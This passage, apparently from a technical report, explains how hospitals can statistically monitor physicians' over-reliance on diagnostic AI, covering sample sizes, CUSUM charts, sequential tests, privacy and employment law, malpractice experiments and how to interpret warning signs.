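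The first prevalence is typical of scans for lung clots and the second of breast screening. A rise is harder to detect with a better AI. If the AI missed only 5% of disease, detecting a rise to 45% would take 32,600 scans per period at 10% prevalence. The table's figures also apply only if reviewers find every AI miss. A hospital that estimates shared misses from a sample of double-negative cases needs more scans, because its counts are uncertain too.

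The archive can make up for some of this. With about 330 AI misses from before rollout, the hospital would need only about 110 afterward to detect the rise to 45%. But the baseline would then reach further back, to a time when the staff and scanners may have been different.

### Several cases from one reader

These formulas treat each case as independent evidence. But a radiologist who trusts the AI too much will tend to miss several of its misses, so ten cases from one reader tell the hospital less than ten cases from ten readers. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the required sample:

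design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

The number of AI misses per reader is *m*, and *ρ* measures how similar one reader's results are to each other. Even a *ρ* of 0.05 means that, at an average miss rate of 30%, readers' true rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With ten cases per reader, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the required sample rises from 163 cases to about 236.

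A sample of 236 cases requires 24 readers if each reads ten. A department with 16 readers would need about 20 cases from each, or 316 in total, because the design effect grows with *m*, the number of cases per reader. With eight readers, no number of cases would be enough, because the sample would never be equivalent to more than 8 ÷ 0.05 = 160 independent cases.

This is too pessimistic if the same people read in both periods. Comparing each reader with their own earlier results removes the lasting differences between readers, leaving only differences in how much each reader changed. The hospital should estimate those from its own data. If it ignores clustering, its intervals will be too narrow.

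### Why a monthly check raises false alarms

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test at a planned time. The risk is higher if staff check a dashboard every month and react to the first significant result. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the risk for repeated 5% tests on accumulating data as 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty, so a year of monthly checks carries a risk of about 20%. If the dashboard instead tests each month's cases separately, the risk over a year rises to 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

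Many hospital charts do not show how much variation to expect by chance. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, cite a review in which 6% of 1,488 charts used by 30 English hospital boards had limits for chance variation. Adding limits to a monthly chart helps only if each month has enough patients. For an event with a baseline rate of 1%, Neuburger and colleagues calculate that a standard chart gives a false signal every 840 patients if each point represents 30 patients, and every 14,400 if each point represents 200. But with the larger groups, the chart takes 600 patients instead of 150 to detect a rise to 3%.

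### Cumulative sum charts

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates after every case and adds up small deviations that no single month would reveal. For physicians' misses among the AI's misses, it works as follows:

1. The hospital sets the baseline miss rate, here 30%, and the rate it wants to detect, here 45%.
2. Each case the physician misses scores log(0.45 ÷ 0.30) = +0.41. Each case the physician finds scores log(0.55 ÷ 0.70) = −0.24.
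3. Analysts add the scores in the order of the scans. Whenever the total falls below zero, they set it back to zero, so a long run of good readings cannot hide a later run of bad ones.
4. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit chosen in advance.
5. After an alarm, the hospital investigates and restarts the chart at zero.

Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, suggest choosing the limit by simulation. A computer generates many sequences of cases at the baseline rate and records the highest total in each. For a false-alarm risk of 5%, the limit is the value that 5% of these highest totals exceed.

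By a rough calculation, a limit of 3 in this example would give a false alarm about every 470 AI misses, or once in eight years at 60 misses a year. It would detect a real rise to 45% after about 46 AI misses on average, or nine months. Both figures depend on the hospital knowing its baseline. If the true rate before rollout was 37% rather than 30%, which a sample of 60 cases is too small to rule out, false alarms would be about four times as frequent.

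Neuburger and colleagues found that CUSUM charts detected increases faster than three other kinds of chart with similar false-alarm rates. When a rate rose from 50% to 65%, the CUSUM took an average of 110 patients to detect the change, while the standard chart took 200. In one hospital's data on deaths after bowel cancer surgery, the CUSUM signaled in month 9 and a standard monthly chart signaled in month 13.

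Waiting for a diagnosis adds to the delay. *CGR-CUSUM*, a study of implant failures, found that a chart based on failure within one year lagged a year behind charts that used the time of each failure. A hospital that follows every patient for 90 days before counting a miss learns of a change at least 90 days late.

The limit also depends on the patients. Wittenberg (2022) simulated more than 100,000 scenarios for cardiac surgery in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* and found fewer false alarms where the average patient risk was higher. If the AI's misses become harder or easier to see, the hospital should adjust the scores for difficulty and recalculate the limit.

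Physicians may not know how to interpret a CUSUM total of 2.7. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, designed a chart for surgeons that plots observed minus expected events and highlights the stretches in which the CUSUM detected a change. In the 400-patient example, physicians missed 27 cases and the baseline predicted 18, so the line would end at +9, which most people can understand as nine extra missed cases.

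### A sequential test with an error budget

The hospital can also keep the ordinary comparison of two miss rates but plan every analysis in advance. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares the 5% risk of a false alarm to $5 in a bank account. Investigators might spend $1 at each interim analysis and $2 at the final one.

1. The hospital sets the total risk at 5%, for a change in either direction, and plans four looks.
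2. It assigns 1% of the risk to each of the first three looks and 2% to the last.
3. It calculates the limit for each look from the planned number of cases.
4. At each look, analysts compare all cases since rollout with the baseline. They stop if the result passes the limit and otherwise wait for the next look.

If physicians missed 49 of 163 AI misses before rollout (30%), the limits for a worsening would be:

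| Look | AI misses since rollout | Risk spent | Physician misses needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 1% | 22 (54%) |
| 2 | 82 | 1% | 39 (48%) |
| 3 | 122 | 1% | 55 (45%) |
| 4 | 163 | 2% | 70 (43%) |

A very large rise would show up at the first look, but a moderate one would probably not show up until the third or fourth. A single test at the end would raise an alarm at 66 misses instead of 70, so the early looks reduce the power of the last one. To restore that power to 80%, the hospital might need up to 208 AI misses per period.

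Vaccine and drug regulators face the same problem. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes MaxSPRT, a test that compares how well the data fit an increased risk with how well they fit no increase. Before surveillance starts, analysts calculate one critical value from the number of times they plan to test the data and the number of cases they expect at each test. They declare a signal as soon as the test statistic exceeds that value.

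Sequential methods generally assume that old data stay the same, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the "anchoring assumption". Hospital data can easily violate it. For example, a patient whom the hospital counted as healthy in March may return in June with a clot that was visible on the first scan. A fixed follow-up period reduces the problem but again delays the answer.

### The case for valid tests with few labels

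Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should monitor AI using formal tests with known error rates. They describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their proposal concerns the AI's performance, but hospitals can apply the same reasoning to monitoring physicians.

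The main test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, which the hospital sets in advance on clinical grounds. This tolerance prevents alarms over differences too small to matter, but it requires more data. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a one-sided 5% test would need about 283 AI misses per period to detect a true rise from 30% to 45% with 80% power, compared with 126 without a tolerance.

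Dolin and colleagues accept the hypothesis of tolerable performance unless the data contradict it, so their test can fail to detect a harmful rise in the miss rate when cases are scarce. The hospital with 60 AI misses per period would pass at a tolerance of 5 points, although its miss rate may have doubled. A hospital should report the confidence interval along with the test result, and should not describe a pass as evidence of safety if the interval includes a harmful rise.

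A label here is an expert's finding on what the patient had. To reduce the number of labels needed, Dolin and colleagues suggest sending experts the most informative cases, or using substitutes such as billing codes and laboratory results. They warn that substitutes can be noisy and become less reliable over time. Billing codes also leave out clots that nobody noticed.

Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, have developed this approach further. Several models predict the answer for the cases, and experts check more of the cases where the predictions are uncertain. The estimate for each case is then:

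prediction + (expert's answer − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

The second part applies only to the cases that experts check. Averaged over all cases, it corrects the models' errors, just as the weights do in a sample of double-negative scans. On synthetic data and three healthcare monitoring tasks, the method gave intervals 10–40% narrower than those from a similar method with one model, at budgets where choosing between models made a difference. To narrow its intervals by the same amount, an ordinary random sample would need about 1.2 to 2.8 times as many labels.

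These savings are useful, but they only reduce the work of finding AI misses, which remain just as rare. If all the models rate a scan as very likely normal, experts will rarely see it, even when the models are wrong. The hospital should therefore set a minimum chance of selection for every scan.

### Ranking physicians mostly ranks chance

American radiologists read an average of 1,777 screening mammograms a year, according to *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (Burnside, Lin and colleagues, 2014). At a prevalence of 0.6%, these include about 11 cancers. An AI that misses 15% of cancers would miss one or two a year per radiologist, so collecting ten misses for one radiologist would take about six years.

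Even ordinary cancer detection rates are unreliable for an individual radiologist. Burnside and colleagues calculated that a radiologist with a typical detection rate needs 2,770 mammograms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above the 10th percentile of American radiologists. For recall rates, 120 are enough, because recalls are much more common than cancers. In their own practice, two of four radiologists fell below the detection threshold in one year, but all four were adequate over three years combined.

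Physicians' scores also vary widely on test sets. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, about 30 of them with cancer, and their sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97%. If all 28 had been equally good, chance alone could have produced a range of roughly 70% to 97%, though this estimate is slightly too wide because they all read the same images. Some of the radiologists probably were better than others, but a ranking would have looked convincing even if they had all been equally good.

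Partial pooling is a fairer way to estimate individual rates. It moves each physician's result toward the department's average, and moves it furthest for those with the fewest cases:

estimate = department's rate + *w* × (own rate − department's rate)

*w* = *m* × *ρ* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Suppose that the department's miss rate on AI misses is 45% and *ρ* is 0.05:

| | Physician C | Physician D |
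|---|---|---|
| AI misses among the physician's cases | 10 | 40 |
| Physician misses | 7 (70%) | 24 (60%) |
| Weight on own record (*w*) | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Partially pooled estimate | 54% | 55% |
| Approximate 95% range | 36–71% | 43–68% |

On the raw figures, C looks clearly worse than D. After pooling, D is slightly worse, and both ranges include the department's average, so there is no good reason to single out either physician. The weight of 0.34 also means that, among physicians with ten cases each, only about a third of the variation in raw miss rates reflects real differences, and the rest is due to chance.

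Partial pooling makes a dangerous physician look closer to average until enough cases accumulate. It also depends on *ρ*, which a small department cannot estimate well. It helps prevent unfair rankings, but a serious miss still deserves a review of that case.

### When the vendor changes the software

At 60 AI misses a year, the hospital needs almost three years to collect 163. If the vendor releases a new version every year, the hospital will never collect that many under one version. It cannot simply pool cases across versions, because each version misses different patients. Amoei and colleagues would require a new audit after every material version change, and acknowledge that this is hardest where updates are frequent.

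The hospital can still use the old data by combining results across versions. It can run each version silently on cases from before rollout, calculate the rise in physicians' miss rate with that version, and average the rises, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If the miss rate rose by 15 points with one version and by 10 with the next, with 60 AI misses per period in each comparison, the combined rise would be 12.5 points, with an interval from just above 0 to about 25. This is more informative than either result alone, but the average means little if physicians rely much more on one version than the other. A CUSUM chart should restart with the new version's baseline.

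### What a small hospital can do

Hubig and colleagues simulated CUSUM charts for hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 relevant patients a year. For the smallest hospitals, most charts raised no alarm within the year even when performance had deteriorated. A small hospital may well see only seven AI misses a year, and using a different chart will not make up for having so few cases.

The best option for a hospital with too few cases of its own is to pool data with other hospitals that use the same version and threshold and search for misses in the same way. Analysts should calculate the change within each hospital first and then combine the changes. Otherwise, the pooled miss rate could rise just because a hospital with a high miss rate contributed a larger share of the cases after rollout. The main drawback of pooling is that it can hide a change at one hospital. If five equally large hospitals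 each have a miss rate of 30% and the rate doubles to 60% at one of them, the pooled rate rises only to 36%.

A hospital can also collect data for longer, but with 20 AI misses a year, it would need about eight years to reach 163. By then, the software and many of the physicians would have changed. Burnside and colleagues point out that data pooled over time may reflect physicians' past skills rather than their current ones.

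A hospital can get results sooner by using measures that every case provides, such as override rates and viewing times. If physicians reject 15% of 500 flags one year and 10% of 500 the next, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1 to 9 percentage points, which is enough to show that their behavior changed. Patients may be better or worse off as a result.

Test sessions with archived cases that the AI missed are another quick option. If eight radiologists each read 20 such cases, they produce 160 readings within days, although these provide less information than 160 independent cases would. Burnside and colleagues propose similar sessions with extra cancers for radiologists who may be underperforming, but caution that real performance is difficult to reproduce in a test. Radiologists tend to be more watchful when cancers are common, so a good result would be weaker evidence about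 their usual performance than a bad one.

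## Privacy, employment and legal limits on watching physicians

Software records what each physician does with every case, so data on override rates and viewing times accumulate quickly. Each record contains a patient's scan and diagnosis, and it also lets the employer examine the physician's clicks and reading times. American law protects the patient much better than the physician. European and British law also gives physicians rights that limit what a hospital can measure.

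### Patients' data

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets hospitals use patients' records for "health care operations" without each patient's permission. These operations include quality improvement and reviews of physicians' performance, so a hospital can link scans, reports, AI outputs and later diagnoses to monitor its own department. HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule limits staff to the information they need for the task. For example, an analyst counting missed clots needs to know which patients were later found to have one, but not their psychiatric histories.

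The rules are stricter for research, which US regulations define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that checks whether its own radiologists have missed more clots since rollout is doing quality improvement. If it uses the same data mainly to find out whether AI causes automation bias in radiologists generally, it is doing research, and normally needs approval from an ethics board and either patients' authorization or a waiver. Planning to publish does not by itself determine whether a project is research, so a hospital in doubt should ask the board before it links any data.

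The pulmonary embolism study was research approved by Yale's ethics board, and it used far more patient data than monitoring requires. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues extracted 60 variables about each patient, including religion and marital status, and 37 categories of other illnesses. They wanted to test whether patients reached radiologists more or less at random, which is a good reason to collect such data in a study of cause and effect. A hospital that only tracks its own miss rates would struggle to justify collecting patients' religion.

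Requiring patient consent reduces the data available for monitoring. Penda Health had ethics approval to use routine records, but only from patients who had signed its general consent form. These patients accounted for 40,745 of 52,409 eligible visits (78%), according to Korom and colleagues. At the same consent rate, a hospital would need about 210 AI misses to get 163 it could use. Patients who refuse may also differ from those who agree.

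In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data and a further condition for health data. Managing health services and conducting scientific research are separate conditions with different safeguards, so a hospital must decide early which one it is relying on. The UK has kept largely the same rules.

The vendor has a legitimate interest in its software's errors. To investigate one, it needs the images, the AI's output, the software version and the confirmed diagnosis, but not the physician's name or reading time. In the pulmonary embolism study, the vendor had the radiologists' names because its software had logged them. A hospital can avoid this by giving each physician a coded login for the AI.

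A vendor that works on a US hospital's behalf signs an agreement limiting what it may do with patients' data. If the vendor wants data for its own product development, the hospital can remove the identifiers first, but HIPAA's standard method deletes every date more precise than the year. Analysts should therefore calculate intervals, such as the minutes from alert to signature, before removing the dates. For purposes such as research and quality improvement, HIPAA also allows a "limited data set" that keeps dates but not names, if the recipient signs a data use agreement.

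### Physicians' data

HIPAA requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. These audit controls help catch staff who look up records without a good reason, but the same logs can show how long a named radiologist had a scan open. HIPAA does little to restrict this second use, because a physician's reading speed is not health information. No general federal law restricts it, although state laws, contracts and union agreements may.

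Under the GDPR, such a log is the physician's personal data, even if the hospital replaces the name with a code but keeps the key. The hospital needs a legal basis for analyzing it. Consent is rarely suitable, because employees may not feel free to refuse. A public hospital would more likely rely on its public task and a private one on its legitimate interests. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to staff, the hospital must first complete a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks and how the hospital will reduce them.

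National employment law can add conditions. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs its agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behavior or performance. German courts apply this rule to software capable of such monitoring, even if the employer bought it for another purpose. An AI viewer that logs clicks would probably need the council's agreement.

The most detailed guidance comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). *Employment practices and data protection* uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what the ICO expects unless there is a good reason to do otherwise. Employers must tell workers about monitoring and should consult them while planning it. ICO (2023) also lists defining a clear purpose and using the least intrusive means among employers' duties. A hospital can answer most questions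 about reading time with existing timestamps, so permanent eye tracking would be hard to defend.

The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* lists keystroke logging as an example of high-risk processing, along with monitoring that could cause workers financial loss, such as performance management. It also describes an employer who judges staff by their time in a case management system, when some staff have adjustments that let them do part of their work outside it. The monitoring is unfair unless the employer takes that work into account. Similarly, a radiologist with poor eyesight who studies scans on a separate magnifying screen could appear hurried if the monitoring missed that time.

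The ICO warns that faulty equipment can produce misleading data, for instance when a computer resets to the wrong time zone. Workers should be able to see the results and challenge them. They can also request their own data and, in some circumstances, object to the monitoring.

The rule on changing purposes affects how a hospital can establish a baseline. In another of the ICO's examples, an employer collects network data to see how much office space its workers use. It should not reuse the data to manage performance without identifying a new lawful basis and showing that the new use is necessary and proportionate. A hospital faces the same problem if it wants to use old security logs to measure viewing times from before rollout. Comparing department averages for patient safety purposes is much easier to justify than retrospectively assessing named radiologists.

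Penda's campaign to reduce unresolved red warnings shows how quickly safety monitoring can turn into performance management. Many clinicians were surprised when managers sent them their individual rates and peer rankings. Private feedback is less intrusive than a public ranking and lets clinicians notice a problem themselves, but they needed a way to show that they had been right to leave a warning unresolved. Penda sought written consent for an anonymous survey of clinicians, while the individual rates came from data its managers already used to run the clinics.

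### What a court can obtain

A patient who sues over a missed diagnosis can ask for the audit trail. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ruled that a hospital had to produce one. An audit trail might show that the radiologist closed the scan after 12 seconds or never opened the AI's output. It can also help the defense, for example by showing that the radiologist spent eight minutes on the images and recorded an opinion before the AI's result appeared.

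Some institutions also keep permanent records of AI findings on the archived images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If a radiologist misses an abnormality that the AI marked, the saved mark would show it to jurors. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's warning that jurors find it hard to excuse the person who missed an abnormality once someone has pointed it out.

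In most court cases, two kinds of US law can prevent the other side from obtaining a hospital's own analysis. State peer-review laws generally protect the proceedings of committees that assess the quality of care. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects and studies safety data.

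Neither protection covers the original records. The patient's lawyers can still obtain the report, the image and the audit log after a committee has reviewed them, and an outside expert can repeat the analysis of that case. The federal protection also excludes information that the hospital keeps separately from its patient safety system, so a court may be able to see a spreadsheet of miss rates that a manager made for staffing decisions. In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that the federal act did not protect incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep.

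State peer-review protection can also fail in federal court, where several appeals courts have refused to apply it when physicians sued hospitals for discrimination. A hospital that monitors overrides might find, as the pulmonary embolism study did, that women and men override the AI at different rates. If it then disciplined a physician partly for her override rate, she could ask to see how it had treated her colleagues. Before it collects any data, the hospital should decide with its lawyers which documents belong to the protected review.

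### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Each participant read one of five versions of the story.

| Version of the brain-bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
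|---|---|
| No AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | One third |
| AI found the bleeding | Nearly three quarters |

The patient's bleeding went untreated in every version of the case, but jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly for overriding a correct AI flag than for missing the bleeding without AI. They were slightly less harsh when the AI had missed it too than when there was no AI, though that difference could be due to chance. If physicians think like these jurors, they will see rejecting a flag as legally dangerous and trusting the absence of one as fairly safe.

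Jurors were more sympathetic to physicians when told the AI's error rates. Monitoring measures these rates, so it may help a hospital's physicians in court. This is one reason to keep the error rates separate from confidential reviews of individual physicians.

Reading order also affected the verdict in a later experiment. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI flag. Of these participants, 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. The difference was about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

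A recorded first judgment could therefore protect physicians as well as help the hospital measure reliance. But the experiment does not show whether jurors valued the independence of the first reading or just that the radiologist had looked twice. It also did not test the most awkward case, in which a physician first sees the bleeding and then drops the finding because the AI flags nothing. A log of that change would be strong evidence for a patient who sued.

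In an earlier experiment on treatment, described in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about physicians who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and then harmed a patient. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, physicians reduced their risk of liability by accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect them in the same way.

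All of these participants judged short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also points out that most malpractice claims settle out of court. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of verdicts, though they are better evidence of what physicians have reason to fear.

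### Whether fear of liability increases agreement

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a small experiment on whether a permanent record changes decisions. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. In one session they believed that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the researchers would delete them. The supposed AI gave eight false alarms and missed four cancers.

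| | Without AI | AI results deleted | AI results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists followed up a healthy patient whom the AI flagged | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Radiologists did not follow up a cancer that the AI missed | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Keeping the results rather than deleting them made a statistically significant difference only for false alarms. The analysis included just five radiologists, and the difference was about two of 40 readings. Wrong AI results had a far larger effect than keeping the results did. The radiologists faced no real lawsuits, so the experiment could have understated the fear they would feel in practice.

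British evidence suggests the opposite. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an interview study of an AI for chest X-rays, radiologists worried about liability before rollout and some were wary of disagreeing with the software at first, but they soon felt comfortable overriding it. These findings may not apply to the United States, where juries often decide malpractice cases.

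Monitoring could add to the pressure on physicians to accept the AI's flags. If they believe that managers or lawyers will count their overrides, they may accept more flags, and agreement with the AI will rise partly because the hospital is measuring it.

### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a department's analysts replace the names of its six radiologists with the codes R1 to R6. Only one of the six works nights, so if a report shows that R4 read all the night scans, everyone in the department knows who R4 is. Even if the report left out shifts, colleagues could still recognize R4 from the month the code first appeared or from a gap during parental leave.

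The department therefore decides to publish figures only for groups of at least five, but this can fail too:

| | AI misses | Physician misses |
|---|---|---|
| All six radiologists (published) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| The five who work days (published) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| The night radiologist (found by subtraction) | 10 | 9 (90%) |

Both published groups are large enough, but readers can combine them to work out one person's results. Ten cases are also too few to judge that person fairly, and night scans may be harder. To prevent such disclosures, someone has to compare every new table with those already published.

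Outside information makes it easier to identify physicians. The pulmonary embolism researchers matched named radiologists to public national registries to obtain their sex and year of graduation from medical school. Someone with access to the linked data could use the same registries to work out who a radiologist is, even if the file contains no names. At a small site, for example, only one woman may have graduated in 2009. The published paper does not name the sites and reports averages for large groups, which reduces this risk, but the linked file still needs strict access controls.

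### Protections and what they cost

| Protection | What the hospital gains | What the analysis loses |
|---|---|---|
| Coded identities | Analysts do not see names | Little, if each physician keeps the same code before and after rollout |
| Minimum group sizes | Reports show fewer individual results | Small sites disappear, and one physician's problem can stay hidden |
| Separation from personnel decisions | Physicians have less reason to hide errors or accept every flag | Managers cannot act directly on a worrying individual result |
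| Deletion dates | Fewer old records can leak or serve a new purpose | Late diagnoses and slow trends |
| Analysis without export | Patients' and physicians' records stay in the hospital | Outside analysts cannot check individual cases |

Coded identities are the best compromise between privacy and analysis. As long as the codes don't change every year, analysts can still compare each physician with their own earlier results and account for multiple cases from the same physician. Someone outside the analysis team should hold the key that links codes to names. Minimum group sizes should apply to published reports but not to the analysis, which needs a separate row for each case.

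Monitoring is hard to keep separate from employment decisions. The Royal College of Radiologists wants departments to discuss AI errors in learning meetings and to name a person who reports regularly to the clinical director. That director may also decide on contracts and promotions, so these reports should contain only group results. A complete ban on identifying physicians would be irresponsible, since a review might reveal an immediate danger to patients. The hospital should write down in advance who may use the key that links results to physicians' names and for what reasons, and tell physicians.

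A single deletion date for all data is a mistake. A hospital may need years to collect enough cases that the AI missed, and follow-up of breast-screening patients is also slow. If it deleted everything after 12 months, it could never answer its main question. Instead, it can delete detailed click logs after a few months and keep only the viewing time, the AI's output, the final report and the outcome. It also has to stop routine deletion of records relevant to an expected lawsuit.

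Hospitals that pool their results can often avoid exporting records. Each one calculates its own change in miss rate and sends the others only that figure and its margin of error. This is enough for a combined estimate, but nobody outside a hospital can tell whether its staff misread the reports or linked the wrong scans. The hospitals should first agree on the analysis software and test it on the same artificial data.

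### Physicians who know that someone is watching

Physicians may read more carefully when they know the hospital is checking their work. A British hospital can't avoid this by monitoring in secret, since the Information Commissioner's Office considers covert monitoring justifiable only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct.

The effect of being observed is most misleading if monitoring begins on the day of rollout. Suppose that, in cases the AI misses, reliance on it immediately raises the physicians' own miss rate from 30% to 45%, but extra care under observation lowers the rate by 10 percentage points. The hospital would first measure 35%, then see the rate climb toward 45% as physicians got used to the monitoring. It might conclude that over-reliance was growing when it had been present from the start. Hospitals should therefore announce and begin monitoring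 several months before rollout, while the AI runs silently, and exclude the first weeks from the baseline.

It is unclear how strong this effect would be. Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists that each one's performance would be compared with the others', and the radiologists still missed many more cancers when the AI was wrong. The experiment had no comparison group without this announcement, so it cannot show whether the announcement helped. The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist who suspected that they were studying his or her behavior. A hospital that is open about its monitoring has to assume that all of its physicians know their behavior is being monitored.

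At Penda, the share of visits whose first rating was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, so they had begun to change their notes before any warning appeared in a visit. These clinicians had received warnings, coaching and rankings over time, and the data cannot separate the effects of those from the effect of being watched.

Some measures are easier to manipulate than others. A radiologist who wants to look thorough can leave a scan open while answering email or move the pointer over the AI's image. The share of AI-missed disease that the radiologist also misses is much harder to manipulate. Nobody knows during the reading which unflagged scans show disease, so the radiologist can improve that figure only by finding more disease.

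## Deciding what a warning sign means and what to do about it

If physicians start to miss more of the disease that the AI misses, they may have become over-reliant on it, or the cases may have become harder to read. The table shows how each of five possible causes should affect the main measures if nothing else has changed.

| Explanation | Agreement with the AI | Viewing time | Overall miss rate | Physicians' miss rate on AI misses |
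|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI got worse | Falls | Steady or longer | Rises | Steady, but there are more AI misses |
| The cases got harder | Falls | Longer | Rises | Rises, but not after adjustment for difficulty |
| Physicians learned when to trust the AI | Rises where the AI is right, but not where it is wrong | Shorter on easy cases | Falls | Steady or lower |
| Over-reliance | Rises even where the AI is wrong | Often shorter, including on AI misses | Can fall, stay level or rise | Rises |
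| Loss of unaided skill | Steady or higher | Steady or longer | Steady with the AI on, higher with it off | Rises |

Agreement is the least reliable of these measures. Physicians who copied every output would agree with the AI 100% of the time, however bad it became. The measure in the last column is the most useful, but over-reliance and lost skill both raise it. To tell these causes apart, the hospital has to see how physicians perform when the AI's output is hidden.

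### A mixed set of signals

Suppose a department reads 4,000 scans for lung clots each year, and 400 show a clot. In the baseline year it ran the AI with its flags hidden, so the "accepted" flags in that column are those the report happened to match.

| | Baseline year | Second year with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that physicians accepted | 312 of 400 (78%) | 334 of 380 (88%) |
| False flags that physicians accepted | 6 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
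| Typical viewing time for unflagged scans | 240 s | 190 s |
| Clots that physicians missed | 52 of 400 (13%) | 46 of 400 (11.5%) |
| Clots that the AI missed | 60 | 80 |
| AI misses that physicians also missed | 18 (30%) | 36 (45%) |

Physicians now agree with the AI more often, read scans faster and miss fewer clots, which suggests that they have learned when to trust it. But they also accept four times as many false flags, so this learning can't be the whole explanation.

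The AI has also become less sensitive. The log contains no software updates, and the AI gives the same outputs as before on a set of old test scans, so the software has not changed. All 20 additional AI misses come from the emergency department, which replaced its scanner in March. At the baseline rate of 30%, physicians would have missed 24 of the 80 clots that the AI missed. The new scanner therefore accounts for about 6 of the 18 additional shared misses. If the clots were also slightly smaller that year, and adjusting for size raises the expected number from 24 to 27, nine of the 18 remain unexplained.

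To distinguish over-reliance from lost skill, the department can mix the 36 recent shared misses and the 18 from the baseline year with normal scans, and have radiologists who did not originally read these scans read them without the AI. The baseline misses are needed for comparison because a second reading always recovers some missed clots by luck. If the radiologists find 6 of the 18 old clots and 24 of the 36 recent ones, many of the recent clots were visible to someone who had not seen the AI's output, which points to over-reliance. If they find only a third of each group, lost skill or harder cases are more likely.

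The department would then have two problems: an AI that works poorly with one scanner and radiologists who trust it too much. It still couldn't be certain of the excess trust, because the 95% confidence interval for the rise from 30% to 45% runs from about −1 to +31 percentage points.

### From a warning to a decision

The department should start with the data and the software, because these checks are quick and can make the others unnecessary. It should confirm that clocks, report templates and reviewers' methods have not changed, then rerun the AI on its test set, because even small updates can change its output substantially. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit of software that counts and measures lung nodules, in which two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up plan.

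If the data are sound, reviewers read a sample of scans without seeing the physician's report or the AI's output. The sample should include scans where the physician accepted the AI's flag and scans that both the physician and the AI called negative.

The analysts then look for affected groups, such as one scanner, the night shift or older patients. A department that tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level should expect one false alarm even if nothing has changed, so a single bad group warrants follow-up but doesn't yet establish a problem.

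At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology (ECR), the British radiologist Hugh Harvey suggested a simple rule for interpreting disagreement with AI (Carey, 2026, *ECR*). If everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI has a problem, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may be that radiologist. This is a reasonable first guess about disagreement, but it can't detect over-reliance, which makes people agree with the AI. In an over-reliant department, the one radiologist who disagrees may be the only one still checking the AI's output.

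The response depends on the cause:

- If the AI got worse, the department can return to the previous version or set a new threshold, and hide the output until it has tested the fix.
- If the cases changed, it should update the expected miss rates and leave the physicians alone.
- If physicians learned when to trust the AI, it should do nothing except keep monitoring.
- If they over-rely on the AI, it can change when and how they see the output.
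- If they have lost skill, it can schedule supervised reading without the AI.

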